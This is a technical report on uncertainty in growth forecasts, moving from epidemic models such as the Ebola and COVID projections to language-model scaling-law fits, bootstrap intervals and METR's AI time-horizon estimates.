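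The shape of growth can change during an epidemic. Tariq, Undurraga and colleagues (2020), in *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020*, estimated p at 0.77 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.81) for March and 0.51 (0.47 to 0.56) for May to July, after the government had reimposed lockdowns. The second fit used a model with a final epidemic size, so the two values are not perfectly comparable, but the March interval was no guide to the later growth pattern.

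### Why running totals give false precision

All of these studies fitted new cases. Many forecasters have instead fitted cumulative cases, which make a much smoother curve and seem to agree better with the model. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, showed that this is misleading. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels and used both kinds of data to calculate 99% confidence intervals for the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The intervals from cumulative cases contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

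The estimates were fairly accurate on average. The intervals were too narrow because least squares assumes that the errors in the data points are independent, while errors in a running total carry forward. If a clinic reports ten cases too many in week 5, every later total is ten too high. When the weekly errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals for weeks j and k (j < k) have a correlation of √(j/k), which is 0.98 for weeks 20 and 21. The week 21 total therefore adds very little information about the error in the fit, but least squares counts it as an independent measurement. The totals are also smooth, which makes the noise look smaller than it is and narrows the intervals further.

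Forecasters can usually recover new cases from published totals. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* did so for Ebola by dividing the increase between two World Health Organization updates by the number of days between them.

The same problem appeared in published work on the West African epidemic. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling papers and found that intervals for the basic reproduction number were about 85% narrower when modellers used cumulative counts. That comparison uses only 16 estimates from a handful of papers, but it agrees with the simulations.

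King and colleagues identify another cause of overconfidence that fitting new cases does not remove. Most simple models are deterministic, so the parameters fix the whole future curve and all scatter around it is treated as measurement error. In a real outbreak, chance also affects the spread itself. One unusually infectious patient in March leads to more cases in April and still more in May. King and colleagues call this process noise, and it makes uncertainty grow faster as the forecast extends further ahead. The generalized-growth bootstrap leaves it out because it draws independent noise around one fixed curve.

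Poisson noise is often too small as well. In their fits to data from Chile, Tariq and colleagues set the variance at 3 times the mean in the first period and 96 times the mean in the second. The standard deviation in the second period was therefore nearly ten times the Poisson value, so a Poisson bootstrap would have produced intervals roughly one-tenth as wide. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* uses real outbreaks to compare Poisson models with models that allow extra variance. The point estimates were the same, but the Poisson intervals for influenza and COVID-19 were too narrow to see on the chart.

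### Forecasting a turning point

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tried to forecast when the growth of COVID-19 in Spain would stop, using a model in which people enter and leave confinement at constant rates. They used data up to March 29, 2020, less than three weeks after schools closed. The model fitted the past well, but its 95% interval ranged from the epidemic levelling off to exponential growth continuing at a lower rate. It gave only a 26% probability that the confinement measures would produce a peak.

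The peak came around April 18. That doesn't show that 26% was wrong, because the forecast assumed only the earlier measures, and the government closed all non-essential businesses on March 30.

In this model, confinement always bends the curve downward at first. Whether cases eventually fall depends on how quickly people leave confinement compared with how quickly they enter it, and the early bend gives little information about that. With the parameter values that Castro and colleagues report, cases eventually double about once a month if 0.7% of confined people leave each day, but halve every three months if 0.2% leave. Yet 18 days after confinement begins, the two epidemics differ by only 7% in active cases, and their growth rates are 13.2% and 12.2% a day, differences that ordinary reporting errors could easily hide.

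Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to simulated data with no noise and still got a wide range of forecasts. They conclude that better data cannot solve the problem. I think this goes a little too far, because perfect data from a known equation would in principle determine the equation's parameters. Their fit treats the amount of noise as unknown, so it keeps some curves that perfect data would rule out. The conclusion is reasonable for real data, and they also found that fitting more days of data did not always narrow the forecast.

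Even with data up to May 9, three weeks after the peak, their forecast for when cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

### The Ebola projections of 2014

The best-known failure of an exponential projection is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Ebola forecast of September 2014. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. The projection assumed no further interventions and no change in people's behaviour. In a short-range test, the model's estimates for dates 11 to 16 days after the end of the data were within 9% of the reported totals.

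CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives the reported case totals as of December 27. The original projection for Liberia was about 226,000 cases, 28 times the reported total of 8,012. The projection for Sierra Leone was 7,600, about 19% below the reported total of 9,409.

Error in the estimated growth rate cannot explain the gap between projected and reported Ebola cases in Liberia. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that cases there were doubling every 15 to 20 days. At that rate, the 2,407 cases reported by September 9 would have grown to between about 105,000 and 370,000 by December 27. Even the lower figure is 13 times the reported total, because the growth process had changed. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the difference to the many actions that followed the first projection, including new treatment units and community education. But Liberia's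 weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before the projection came out on September 26, so the slowdown cannot all have been a response to it.

Meltzer and colleagues had warned that trends might not continue and that projections might be better limited to about three months. Other groups made similar errors. In the review by Chretien and colleagues, 18 of 22 models that assumed no additional response projected too many cases. The average percentage error rose by 29% for each additional week forecast ahead, which would compound to a factor of 2.8 over four weeks and about 21 over twelve.

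Forecasts that damped future growth in some way had errors 90% smaller than those that didn't. But this result comes from one epidemic that did slow down, and damping will look good whenever growth slows.

### Applying these methods to AI trends

The comparison below is this report's own, not a published finding, although Chowell and colleagues also intend their methods for growth processes other than disease.

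The warning about running totals applies to a chart of the longest time horizon of any AI, because each year's level is the previous level plus the year's gain. In the invented five-year example from the first section, averaging the yearly gains gave a 95% interval of 1.43 to 2.37 doublings a year. A straight line fitted to the six levels (0, 1.4, 3.3, 5.4, 7.1 and 9.5) has a slope of 1.91, almost the same as the average gain, but the standard formula gives an interval of 1.72 to 2.09, less than half as wide. If the gains are independent, the true standard error of that slope is about 0.175, but the formula gives 0.065.

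How far this applies to a real chart depends on where the scatter comes from. An unusually productive year raises every later level, while a lucky result on one model's tests affects only that model's point, which fits the assumptions of least squares much better. Time horizon data contain both kinds of error, and a forecaster can fit the levels and the gains separately to see how much the interval changes.

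Simulating data and refitting the model also works for AI forecasts, provided the simulation includes process noise. In the same example, uncertainty about the average rate gives a range of ±1.4 doublings after three years. Adding the random variation in each year widens the range to ±2.3 doublings and raises the error in the horizon from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 5.

Forecasters can use the growth-shape parameter, p, to test whether an AI trend is exponential. They replace C with the time horizon, fit p along with r, and project the trend under every value of p that the data allow. Small differences in p change the forecast noticeably. If the next doubling takes 130 days, ten doublings take 3.6 years when p = 1, 4.2 years when p = 0.95 and 3.1 years when p = 1.05. Epidemiologists usually cap p at 1, but that would be a mistake for AI because METR's doubling time gets shorter the later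 the fit starts, which suggests faster-than-exponential growth (p > 1). Damping, which greatly improved Ebola forecasts, would have made forecasts of this trend worse.

Interpreting p is harder for AI than for epidemics, because cases are a natural unit, whereas time horizons are measured on a scale that someone chose. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal ratios of human time do not correspond to equal steps in difficulty. The trend could therefore bend because of the scale, even if the pace of progress had not changed.

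Poisson noise suits counts, but not AI time horizons. It shrinks as a percentage when the count grows, which is why ten extra days were enough to reveal the shape of the simulated outbreak. A time horizon is estimated from a fixed set of tasks, and the estimate gets less certain as AI systems approach the longest tasks in the set. The newest points on the chart have the most influence on p and are also the noisiest, so waiting for more growth may not reveal the shape of the growth curve unless evaluators also add longer tasks.

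AI forecasts also have no equivalent of the number of susceptible people, which limits how large an epidemic can get. That limit did little to constrain forecasts in 2014, though, because 226,000 cases would have been only about 5% of Liberia's population.

The generation time has no clear counterpart in AI either. Epidemiologists can measure it by tracing who infected whom, and Tariq and colleagues used an average of 5.2 days for COVID-19. Epidemiologists use it to convert a growth rate into a reproduction number and to judge how many rounds of transmission their data cover. The gap between AI model releases depends on companies' schedules and is not a fixed step in the growth process. Advice such as "use at least three generations of data" therefore can't be applied directly, and a forecaster has to run simulations with the actual dates and noise levels to find out how much data would reveal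 a bend.

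## Fitting a loss law and checking whether the data fix the exponent

Like the growth-shape parameter in an epidemic model, the floor in a loss law bends the curve on logarithmic axes, and a forecaster has to estimate both from data in which the bend is slight. A computer can fit the law quickly, but checking whether very different parameter values would fit just as well takes more work.

### The standard procedure

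The usual procedure comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study. It fits the two-input law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, as follows:

1. For a trial set of parameters, predict the loss of every run and take the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. These log residuals are close to percentage errors, so 0.01 means about 1% too high.
2. Turn each residual z into a penalty, using the Huber loss. The penalty is z²/2 if z is within ±0.001, and 0.001·(|z| − 0.0005) otherwise. The average penalty is the fitting loss, which is separate from the language model's own loss.
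3. Lay out a grid of starting points, with five values of log E, six each of log A and log B, and five each of α and β. That makes 4,500 combinations.
4. From each starting point, run L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves the parameters downhill using the slope of the fitting loss and an estimate of its curvature.
5. Keep the result with the lowest fitting loss.

The Huber loss limits the influence of bad runs. A run 5% off the curve counts about five times as much as one 1% off, whereas with squared errors it would count 25 times as much.

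The fit is run from a grid of starting points because L-BFGS can stop at a local minimum, and even the best of 4,500 attempts may not be the best possible fit. On data from Meta's Llama 3 models, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a lower fitting loss from 32 starting points than from 3,125. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted the Chinchilla data starting from the published parameters and ended up almost exactly at the published law, although the full grid found a better fit elsewhere. The algorithm can also stop too early, as it did in the original Chinchilla fit.

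The fitted exponents also depend on the choice of penalty. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs in several ways. The data exponent β was 0.459 with squared errors in the loss, 0.443 with errors in its logarithm, and 0.408 with a version that gives outliers less weight. The corresponding exponents for compute, αβ/(α + β), are 0.199, 0.196 and 0.181.

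### A valley of near-optimal fits

Suppose the seven pilot runs from the earlier example, which span 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, follow a loss law with a floor of 2, an exponent of 0.15 and no noise. The table shows what happens if a developer fixes the exponent at some other value and fits the floor and coefficient by least squares.

| Exponent held at | Best floor | Largest miss on the seven runs | Predicted loss at 10^24 FLOP | Compute to reach a loss of 2.21 |
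|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 2.03 | 10^22.7 |
| 0.12 | 1.74 | 0.015 | 2.11 | 10^23.1 |
| 0.15 (true) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.21 | 10^24 |
| 0.18 | 2.17 | 0.015 | 2.30 | 10^26.8 |
| 0.21 | 2.29 | 0.030 | 2.37 | never |

The curve passes within 0.015 of every run for any exponent from 0.12 to 0.18. Noise of 2% in the excess loss would move the runs by 0.012 to 0.034, so the developer could not reliably reject any of these fits. Yet the compute they predict is needed to reach a loss of 2.21 varies by a factor of about 5,000.

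Within the range of the data, a higher floor almost offsets a larger exponent, as in the earlier error calculation. The two can therefore increase together over a wide range with little change in the fitting loss.

The same pattern appears in real runs. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues carried out more than 250 training runs with five optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. They fitted a separate law for each optimizer, then left out one run at a time and refitted. For AdamW, the usual choice, α was 0.49 ± 0.03 but A was 4,966 ± 4,612. The two moved together so that A/N^α hardly changed. At 300 million parameters, raising α by 0.03 divides A/N^α by 1.8, and making A 1.8 times larger cancels this.

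The fitted floors also varied, from 1.80 for the Scion optimizer to 2.11 for AdamW, even though the models were all trained on the same text. Across the five optimizers, α rose in the same order as the floor, from 0.34 to 0.49. The valley would produce this pattern even if the true exponents were all equal.

### How far apart the forecasts can be

The 74.6-fold disagreement about compute in Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic example is between two fits to the same ten runs, which span 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and have 2% noise. They generated the runs from a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7×10^18 FLOP, and they chose this shape so that several ordinary laws would fit it about equally well. The two fits have fitting losses within 0.12% of each other, and the better one is within 0.02% of the best possible fitting loss.

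Checking the residuals would have revealed the problem in this example. The lowest fitting loss, 5.92×10^−5, corresponds to an average error of about 6% per run, whereas 2% noise would produce an average error of less than 2%. Neither curve has the right shape, and a developer who knew the noise level from repeated runs would have rejected both.

Mlodozeniec and Frei used four real datasets of 81 to 149 training runs each: Chinchilla, Llama 3, a set from Apple, and Delphi, an open project that also tested its forecast on much larger runs. They applied the standard fitting procedure to each dataset with 3,125 starting points and recorded the fitting loss. Then they searched for parameter settings with no higher fitting loss that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed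 between these two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum, so the search accepted alternatives up to that much worse than the best fit. Denser grids generally narrowed the range. However, the search for extremes was local and may have missed wider pairs. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore measure the uncertainty left by the usual procedure, and the data alone may leave less.

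### Certified envelopes

Mlodozeniec and Frei check how good a fit is using branch and bound, a search method that can prove that no other fit within stated parameter ranges is much better. They describe each power-law term by its value at the smallest run and by e^(−α), the fraction of the term that remains when the input grows by a factor of e. In these coordinates, increasing any parameter never lowers the predicted loss of any run.

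This makes it easy to test a whole box of parameter settings at once. Suppose a box covers floors from 1.5 to 1.6, heights from 0.8 to 0.9, and exponents from 0.20 to 0.25. For a run with 100 times the smallest compute, the predictions range from 1.75 to 1.96. If the measured loss is 2.05, every setting in the box underpredicts it by at least 4.6%. Averaging the penalties for the smallest possible misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

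If the bound is worse than the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each half. It stops when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.

A second search finds the highest and lowest predictions at a target compute among all near-optimal fits. These form an envelope guaranteed to contain the prediction of every fit within the tolerance, and fits only slightly outside the tolerance reach its edges. For the three-parameter law, each edge took less than a minute to compute. For the five-parameter law, tight tolerances required too much computation, so the ranges for the four real datasets lack this guarantee.

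The method treats the measured losses as exact, so the envelope is not a confidence interval. A new set of random seeds would produce different losses and a different envelope. The tolerance also does not correspond to a fixed confidence level. In a three-parameter least-squares fit to ten runs, a standard 95% interval for one quantity includes fits with a squared error up to about 80% above the minimum. With 100 runs, the limit is about 4%. An envelope with a 1% tolerance can therefore be much narrower than a 95% confidence interval.

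The envelope also depends on the formula being fitted. In the synthetic example, the certified range for the loss at 3×10^23 FLOP is 0.120 to 0.239, but the curve that generated the data gives about 0.045. The range is too high because the fitted law models the change in slope as the approach to a floor, while the true curve has no floor and keeps falling.

### Bias in parabola fits

Many developers avoid the five-parameter fit by using fixed-compute runs. At each of several compute budgets, they train models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens. For each budget, they fit a parabola to loss against log N and take its lowest point as the best model size. They then fit a straight line to the log of the best size against the log of compute. The slope estimates β/(α + β), the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute, but it doesn't show how fast the loss falls.

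Czech and colleagues showed that this method gives wrong answers even without noise. When α and β differ, the true curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, so a symmetrical parabola puts the minimum in the wrong place. If the runs are centred on the true best size at every budget, the error is the same factor at every budget, so the slope is correct but the predicted sizes and token counts are still wrong.

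| Exponents (α, β) | Sizes from ½ to 2 times the best | Sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.28 | 0.3% too few tokens | 5.1% too few tokens |
| 0.465, 0.155 | 1.7% too few tokens | 23% too few tokens |

These errors are for a forecast at 10^24 FLOP from budgets of 10^17 to 10^21. Developers don't know the best model size in advance, so their runs are often not centred on it. If the runs drift further off-centre as the budget grows, the fitted slope is also wrong, and the error increases with extrapolation distance. Resampling the runs can't reveal this bias, because it is much the same in every refit.

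For Llama 3, Czech and colleagues found that the parabola method put the optimal number of training tokens at 3.8×10^25 FLOP about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full law did. If the direct fit is right, using the parabola method's estimate would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). The two methods nearly agreed after the researchers removed off-centre runs and budgets with almost flat curves.

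They recommend simplifying the direct fit by searching over only the two exponents, α and β. Once those are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so least squares gives the best values of those three exactly. In one example, this reduced the ratio between the steepest and gentlest curvature of the fitting surface from 3.5×10^11 to about 11. In thousands of noisy simulations with off-centre runs, the largest error in β/(α + β) was 716% with parabola fits, 44% with the standard procedure and 34% with the new method.

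Separating the linear parameters makes the best fit easier to find, but if another exponent fits almost as well, it still will. The method also requires squared errors in the loss itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that it does not work directly with the Huber loss on logarithms, which extrapolated better in their experience.

### Exponents and the training optimizer

A forecast also assumes that the large run follows the same law as the small ones, but a new optimizer might change the law. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured exponents in random-feature regression, a simplified setting in which training adjusts only the last layer of a network. On data statistically similar to natural language, the exponent was 0.12 ± 0.07 with plain gradient descent, 0.16 ± 0.07 with a stand-in for AdamW, and 0.31 ± 0.03 with a stand-in for Muon,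 a newer optimizer.

If language models behaved like this, a forecast based on the AdamW exponent would overestimate the loss of a Muon run by a factor of 2.7 after a thousandfold increase in model size, starting from equal losses. But the step-by-step methods stopped after 2,000 steps at every size, so part of the difference may come from unfinished training. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the result carries over to large language models. A steeper exponent should make Muon's speed advantage over AdamW grow with model size, but they cite a study in which the advantage of Muon and a similar optimizer shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters.

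Evidence from language models mostly favours a constant shift. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extracted from an earlier study compute exponents of 0.049 to 0.051 for different optimizers. The better optimizers lowered the whole log-log line of loss against compute, with almost no change in its slope.

Volkova and colleagues took the floor, coefficients and exponents of their loss law from the AdamW runs and gave every other optimizer two multipliers, one for model size and one for data. Muon behaved as if it had 2.08 times as much data as AdamW in one model family and 1.41 times as much in another. The shared law fitted the observed runs less closely than a separate law for each optimizer did. But when they fitted both kinds of law to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared law had less than half the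 squared error. This supports sharing the exponents, although only over a short extrapolation.

### Other formulas

The standard law adds a model-size term to a data term, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is not true of their data, where increasing both together lowers the loss more than the separate gains would suggest. They add one parameter, k:

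L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k = 1 gives the standard law. On the paper's own 134 runs, the fitted k was 0.31, and the average error for three much larger runs fell from 5.17% with the standard law to 0.70%. On Farseer, a public set of runs, the error at the furthest scales fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. On the Chinchilla data, the two laws were about equally accurate.

With the best split between size and data, the excess loss in the coupled law falls as compute to the power −kαβ/(α + β). Putting in the published parameters shows how much the formula affects the exponent:

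| Data | Formula | Floor | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Standard | 0.45 | 0.127 |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Videau and colleagues' runs | Standard | 1.75 | 0.162 |
| Videau and colleagues' runs | Coupled | 1.14 | 0.105 |

The lower floor again comes with a smaller exponent. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor on Farseer is near zero, because none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off. The data therefore determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. Refitting either formula to different subsets of the data changed its exponents by only a few percent, much less than the difference between the two formulas' exponents.

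A good fit inside the range doesn't show which formula to use. The standard law explained more than 99% of the variation in held-out runs within the range on both datasets, but still did worse beyond it. More parameters don't always help, since a nine-parameter formula did worse than the coupled law in most tests. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a far more flexible formula whose slope can change at several breaks, and report that it extrapolates more accurately than the standard law. But runs well below a break contain little information about where it is.

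### Checking a fit

A developer can run four checks on an existing set of runs without training any new models:

1. **Plot the valley.** Hold the exponent at a series of values, refit everything else each time, and plot the fitting loss and the forecast against the exponent. If the forecast changes a lot while the fitting loss barely rises, the data do not fix the exponent. Comparing the average residual with the scatter between repeated runs also shows whether even the best fit has the wrong shape.

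2. **Drop the smallest runs.** Refit without the smallest run, then without the smallest two, and so on. Some movement is normal. In the seven-run example with a known floor, dropping two runs changes the exponent by about 0.004 (one standard deviation) through noise alone, so a change of more than about 0.009 suggests that the small runs follow a different curve. Li and colleagues note that several studies discard their smallest models before fitting. A developer who does this should report the forecast with and without them.

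3. **Vary the floor.** Fix the floor at several plausible values, including one from a larger study that used the same data and tokenizer, and refit the exponent for each. Models trained on the same text should also be fitted with a shared floor, to see whether differences between their exponents disappear.

4. **Compare formulas.** Fit the standard law, the coupled law and a simple power law in compute to the cheaper runs, and use each to predict the most expensive ones. On Farseer, Videau and colleagues found average errors of 2.34% for the standard law and 0.60% for the coupled one. Separate power laws for each ratio of tokens to parameters came in at 0.99%, so the simplest formula beat the standard one. If several formulas predict the held-out runs about equally well, the developer should carry all of them forward to the target and report the full range of their forecasts.

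## Bootstrap intervals: what to resample and what they leave out

A fit gives one exponent, and the forecaster needs to know how different it could have been. A bootstrap estimates this, as in the epidemic forecasts, by refitting the law to many altered datasets and taking percentiles of the resulting predictions. Using more datasets only makes the percentiles more stable. The method of altering them matters much more, because the interval covers only the kinds of variation that the resampling imitates.

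### Runs, residuals and simulated noise

The simplest method is to resample runs. From n training runs, the forecaster draws n at random with replacement. Each run keeps its own error, so the method allows the noise to vary with scale. But it requires many independent runs. With the seven pilot runs used earlier, a resample contains only 4.6 different runs on average. About one resample in ten omits both the smallest and the largest run, which constrain the slope most. About 8% contain three or fewer different runs. A law with a floor, a coefficient and an exponent can often fit three points exactly, including their noise, so refitting it to these resamples can give almost any exponent.

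Resampling residuals keeps the full range of compute in every refit. The forecaster fits the law once, adds a randomly chosen residual from that fit to each run's predicted loss, and refits the law with every run's compute unchanged. Keeping compute fixed makes sense for pilot runs because the developer chose their sizes in advance. The method assumes that the curve has the right shape and that errors are equally large at every scale. If poor tuning makes the small runs noisier, the method assigns some of their errors to the large runs.

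Residuals are also smaller than the true errors, because the fit is chosen to lie close to the points. With n runs and k fitted parameters, they are typically √((n − k)/n) times as large, so the residuals from a straight line fitted to seven runs are about 15% too small.

The forecaster can instead simulate new errors from a specified distribution, as epidemiologists do with Poisson counts. The simulation can include any feature of the errors that the forecaster can specify, such as extra noise in small runs or an error that several runs share. If the specified distribution is wrong, the interval will be wrong too. Every simulated dataset also follows the fitted formula, so the spread of the refits can't show that the formula has the wrong shape.

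The exact formula gives a standard for judging these methods on the seven runs with a known floor. The table shows the 95% band for the line at 10^24 FLOP and how often a band of that width would contain the true value.

| Method | Band in excess loss | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | ±9.0% | 95% |
| Simulated noise of the estimated size | ±6.8% | 89% |
| Resampled residuals, uncorrected | ±5.8% | 84% |

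Both bootstrap bands are too narrow because their percentiles leave out uncertainty in the noise level, which the t multiplier in the exact formula accounts for. With fifty runs, the bootstrap and exact bands are almost the same width.

### Checkpoints and subsamples

Developers often save a model several times during training and use each checkpoint as a data point. Ten checkpoints from one run share the same random seed, data order and hyperparameters, so if one lies above the curve, the others probably do too. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 times what it would be with independent errors. A bootstrap that draws checkpoints one at a time treats the errors as independent, so its standard error for the height of the curve is about √8.2 ≈ 2.9 times too small.

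The remedy is to resample whole runs and keep all the checkpoints of each. When the data have several layers, the forecaster can resample groups first and then members within each group. Resampling groups fails when there are few of them, however many members each has. For example, two hundred checkpoints from five runs provide only five runs to resample.

Another common check is to refit the law many times, each time to a random 90% of the data drawn without replacement. The standard deviation of these estimates understates the error of the fit, because any two subsamples share at least 80% of the full dataset and so give similar estimates. For an average, and approximately for a fitted exponent, this standard deviation is only a third of the true standard error. In general, with m of the n runs in each subsample, the forecaster has to multiply the standard deviation by √(m/(n − m)) to get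 the standard error. This factor is 3 for 90% of the data, 2 for 80% and 1 for half.

Leaving out one run at a time is the extreme case, and with 50 runs the correction is a factor of 7. Volkova and colleagues used refits of this kind, with roughly 50 runs per optimizer, to get their exponent of 0.49 ± 0.03 for AdamW. How to interpret the ±0.03 therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the correction.

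### The Chinchilla replication

A bootstrap can also fail when the refits don't finish. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), the exponent that relates the best model size to compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues checked it without access to the original data. They used a chart from the paper's electronic file, in which each dot's position gave a run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. This recovered 245 of the study's 400 or more runs. They set aside five with unusually high losses, then resampled the remaining 240 with replacement 4,000 times.

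The standard error of the exponent was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or fifty times the published width. Having fewer runs explains almost none of the difference, since using 240 runs instead of 400 would widen an interval by a factor of only about 1.3. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the published precision would have required about 600,000 runs, because errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs.

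One of the original study's lead authors later explained that this happened because the fitting program averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging made the fitting loss and its slope hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer reached its stopping threshold before it reached the minimum, both in the main fit and in every bootstrap refit. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values, and the spread of the bootstrap estimates reflected that small movement.

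The narrow interval was also too low. The replication estimated the exponent at 0.513, more than three of its own standard errors above the published value. The published fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla itself on 20. The new fit agreed with 20, but at 10^26 FLOP it was consistent with anything from 4 to 40. The best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute to the power 1 − 2a, where a is the exponent, so an error in a is doubled in the ratio's exponent. Over a millionfold increase in compute, a difference of one standard error in a changes the ratio by a factor of 1.6.

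The replication's own interval depends on leaving out five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which the standard formula fits badly. With them included, the estimate of a stayed at 0.51, but its standard error rose from 0.018 to 0.032. The data exponent β rose from 0.37 to 0.45, and the coefficient B became 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650. A resample of 245 runs draws these outliers five times on average, but it can easily draw them two or eight times, and the fit changes accordingly. The bootstrap can show that these runs affect the fit, but deciding whether to include them requires a judgment about where the formula applies. A developer could reasonably report both versions.

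The standard error of B also shows why forecasters use percentiles. B has to be positive, but the range 12,530 plus or minus two standard errors extends far below zero.

### Errors that recent bootstraps leave out

A modern bootstrap with a properly converged optimizer can still leave out most of the uncertainty, usually because the forecaster fixed something before resampling. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models on simulated hardware that makes random errors. They fitted a separate loss law for each error rate, with 1,500 bootstrap resamples for each. Their largest models, at about a billion parameters, were too small to determine the loss floor, so they fixed the floor at about 1.5 in every fit. The intervals for the other parameters therefore leave out any uncertainty about the floor. In the seven-run example, estimating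 the floor instead of fixing it made the standard error of the exponent 6.8 times larger.

The missing error affects the paper's main finding, a new term that makes the excess loss of error-trained models fall faster as they grow. On logarithmic axes, this term bends the line downward, and so does a floor set too high. McCourt and colleagues report that the choice of floor had no qualitative effect and that the trend is visible in processed data without any fit, which is better evidence than the intervals. Some of their shaded bands are interquartile ranges, which contain only the middle half of the refits. If the refits follow a normal distribution, a 95% band would be almost three times as wide.

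Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, fitted the standard two-input law to models that predict stock market orders and resampled the residuals. Resampling residuals assumes the formula is correct, so they also tested the formula by leaving out one of their five model sizes at a time and predicting it from the other four. The average error was 0.66%. A fit to models of up to 366 million parameters predicted the loss at 1.27 billion parameters to within 0.53%.

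Those percentages refer to the total loss, most of which is the fitted floor of 5.37. The model-size term at 1.27 billion parameters is only 0.106, so an error of 0.53% in the total, or about 0.03, is more than a quarter of that term. The test supports forecasts of the loss over a 3.5-fold increase in model size, but it is much weaker evidence about the exponent.

Bootstrap refits all use the same curve, so they also repeat any error in choosing it. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. They fitted three formulas to runs with up to 8 passes and predicted the loss at 16. The typical error was 0.257 for a formula in which every pass helps equally, 0.031 for a power law and 0.009 for a curve that levels off. Bootstrapping the first formula would have produced thousands of refits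 with nearly the same error.

### METR's nested bootstrap

METR's time horizons come from about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and a family contains between one and twenty similar tasks. A system that solves one task in a family will probably solve others, and several attempts at one task are more alike still. So the resampling has three levels, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains:

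1. Draw task families at random with replacement.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each chosen task, draw from the system's recorded attempts with replacement.
4. Recalculate the weights, which give each task in a large family less influence, and refit the success curve to find the horizon.

The original paper by Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times.

Resampling only the attempts would show how much a score might change if the same system tried the same tasks again. Also resampling tasks and families shows how much it might change with a different suite, which is usually the larger effect. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five systems on the same tasks under both setups. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes, well inside the interval of 56 to 247 minutes from the old setup. METR notes that this is a weak test of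 whether the setups differ, because the interval includes variation from the choice of tasks and both runs used the same ones. A test that paired the results task by task found significant differences for two other systems.

The table gives the 95% intervals, in hours, for several systems. The last two columns give the factor by which each end of the interval differs from the estimate.

| System | Tasks in suite | Horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
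|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 228 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 228 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

In a note that METR published, one of the original paper's main authors took the first Opus 4.5 interval at face value and admitted having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

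### Why the intervals widen when long tasks run out

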